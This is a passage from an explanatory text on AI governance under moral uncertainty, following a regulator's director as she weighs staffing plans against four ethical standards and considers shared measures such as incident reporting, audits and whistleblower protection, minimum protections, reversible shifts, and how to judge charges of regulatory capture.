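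A vote can carry a lot of weight even with someone who isn't sure that procedure is what matters. Suppose the legislature in the example publicly debates the three plans and chooses A. The director no longer has to guess the procedural scores and might give A 100 and the other two zero. The totals become 62 for A, 53 for B and 40 for C. If the legislature had chosen C, C would have won with 60, and if it had chosen B, B would have won with 73. The legislature's choice comes first in all three cases, although the director's credence in the procedural standard is only 0.2.

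So she can defer to a fair vote without believing that only fairness matters, though the argument gives her no reason to defer to a sham consultation. The argument isn't conclusive, because it adds up scores from different standards without a known way to convert between them, and the extra weight a longtermist gives to future people could still justify overriding the vote.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

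AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggest that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could work together without settling their differences. They take the idea from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do and leave open why. For example, countries with very different philosophies could accept the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

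Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and action is urgent. They also think that a divided field loses influence. In 2003, a public quarrel between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of nanotechnology. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals they agreed on, and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

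Some measures in AI policy suit this approach because people have a reason to support them under each of the four standards:

| Measure | Expected harm | Procedure | Representation | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Better estimates of how often systems fail | Legislators can see what they are meant to oversee | Affected people learn that they are affected | Victims get evidence for a claim |
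| Independent audits | Auditors find faults before they spread | Someone outside the company checks its promises | Affected groups can propose what auditors test | Auditors can uncover violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings arrive earlier | Companies find it harder to mislead regulators | Workers can speak without losing their jobs | The law protects employees who refuse to take part in a wrong |

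The agreement can break down over the details. If a law defines an incident as a break-in or a death, a company never has to report a hiring tool that unfairly rejects 5,000 people, so whoever writes the definition is ranking risks again. Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest of the three to agree on, since a single provision can protect both an employee who reports bias and one who reports a dangerous model.

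Stix and Maas warn that people may agree only on a vague principle, such as developing AI responsibly, which commits nobody to anything. An agreement may also fail when the technology changes, because nobody worked out its limits. And people who agree early may cut short a debate that would have led them to a better policy.

The approach fails when staff or money must be divided. A longtermist and a defender of rights can both vote for whistleblower protection at no loss to either. But every person the agency moves to testing models is one fewer to investigate complaints. Plan B may be a good compromise, but it isn't an agreement of Sunstein's kind, because each of them prefers a different plan and may reopen the question as soon as she has the votes. Even the shared measures need some of the same 100 staff to read the reports and check the audits.

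### Checking the facts and setting minimum protections

Before weighing the standards, the director should find out whether the facts would settle the matter. A's score of 100 under the expected-harm standard depends on a forecast that 90 people can prevent much more harm than 50. She could test this by trying the larger team for a few months. If the extra tests never changed a company's decision to release a model, A's score might fall below B's 70. No standard would then rank A first, and she could drop it without deciding which standard is right. A similar check might show that 50 people can handle every open complaint, which would raise B's score under the rights-based standard.

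If people still disagree about which standard is right, a decision-maker can set a minimum under each one and reject any plan that falls below any of them. For example, an agency might promise to answer every complaint within a fixed time and to keep enough specialists to test each new frontier model before release. It might also publish the reasons for its priorities so that a parliamentary committee can challenge them, and let affected groups put items on its agenda and receive a written reply.

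Minimum protections don't require converting points between standards, because each minimum applies within one standard. If the minimum is 50 points under every standard, A fails under three standards, C fails under one, and B passes under all four. Even if a longtermist thinks expected-harm points are worth a thousand times more than the others, A still fails under the rights-based standard, where it scores zero.

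However, somebody has to choose the minimum, and if it is 65 points, even B fails, because it scores only 60 under two of the standards. When every plan fails, the agency should ask for more staff and use the failure as a clear argument to a finance ministry. If it doesn't get them, it will have to lower one of the minimums and explain why. An emergency might also justify going below a minimum for a while, if the agency publishes its reasons and an end date. Without that exception, a rule that protects complaints could stop the agency from responding to an attack about to kill thousands of people.

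### Reversible shifts and charges of capture

Since the director may be wrong about the standard as well as the facts, she should prefer changes she can undo. She could move 20 people to model testing for a year and announce in advance what evidence would make her move them back. She would then still be able to change course, which Open Philanthropy valued.

But a temporary shift can do some permanent harm. Experienced investigators may leave and not return, and an applicant whose complaint the agency ignored this year has still lost the job. Moving too slowly can also do permanent harm, since no review can undo a catastrophe. The director therefore has to judge which mistake would be harder to repair, and sometimes a large, early shift will be the better choice.

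The rule for what happens on the review date matters as much as the date itself. If the shift continues by default, its supporters only need to keep the review off the agenda, while its opponents only need to cause a delay if it ends by default. This default is the disagreement point in practice. It seems fairest to require the agency to decide either way and publish its reasons, with a minimum protection in place until it does.

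The same uncertainty affects charges of capture, because whether a shift went against the public interest depends on the standard used. A critic might be 90% sure that lobbying caused a shift but only 60% sure that the shift was wrong. If the two judgments are independent, she should be only 54% confident that it was capture.

Whether that is enough depends on what she wants to happen next. It makes sense to act on the charge if

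probability of capture × cost of missing it > probability of no capture × cost of a false charge

If she only wants the agency to publish records of its meetings with companies, a false charge does little harm. If missing real capture would do nine times as much harm as a false charge, she should ask for the records when she thinks capture is at least 10% likely. Cancelling the shift is more serious, because it could destroy a good policy and discourage companies from telling officials about dangers in their own models. If a wrongful cancellation would do four times as much harm as leaving a captured policy in place, she should be at least 80% confident of capture before demanding cancellation.

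If Carpenter and Moss are right that false alarms are the more common mistake, critics should lower their estimates of how likely capture is. But they shouldn't ignore weak evidence, because it can justify a request for records even when it can't justify a verdict. Review dates also help. If a shift in priorities will end in a year unless the agency defends it in public, failing to notice capture does less harm, and critics can wait for better proof.
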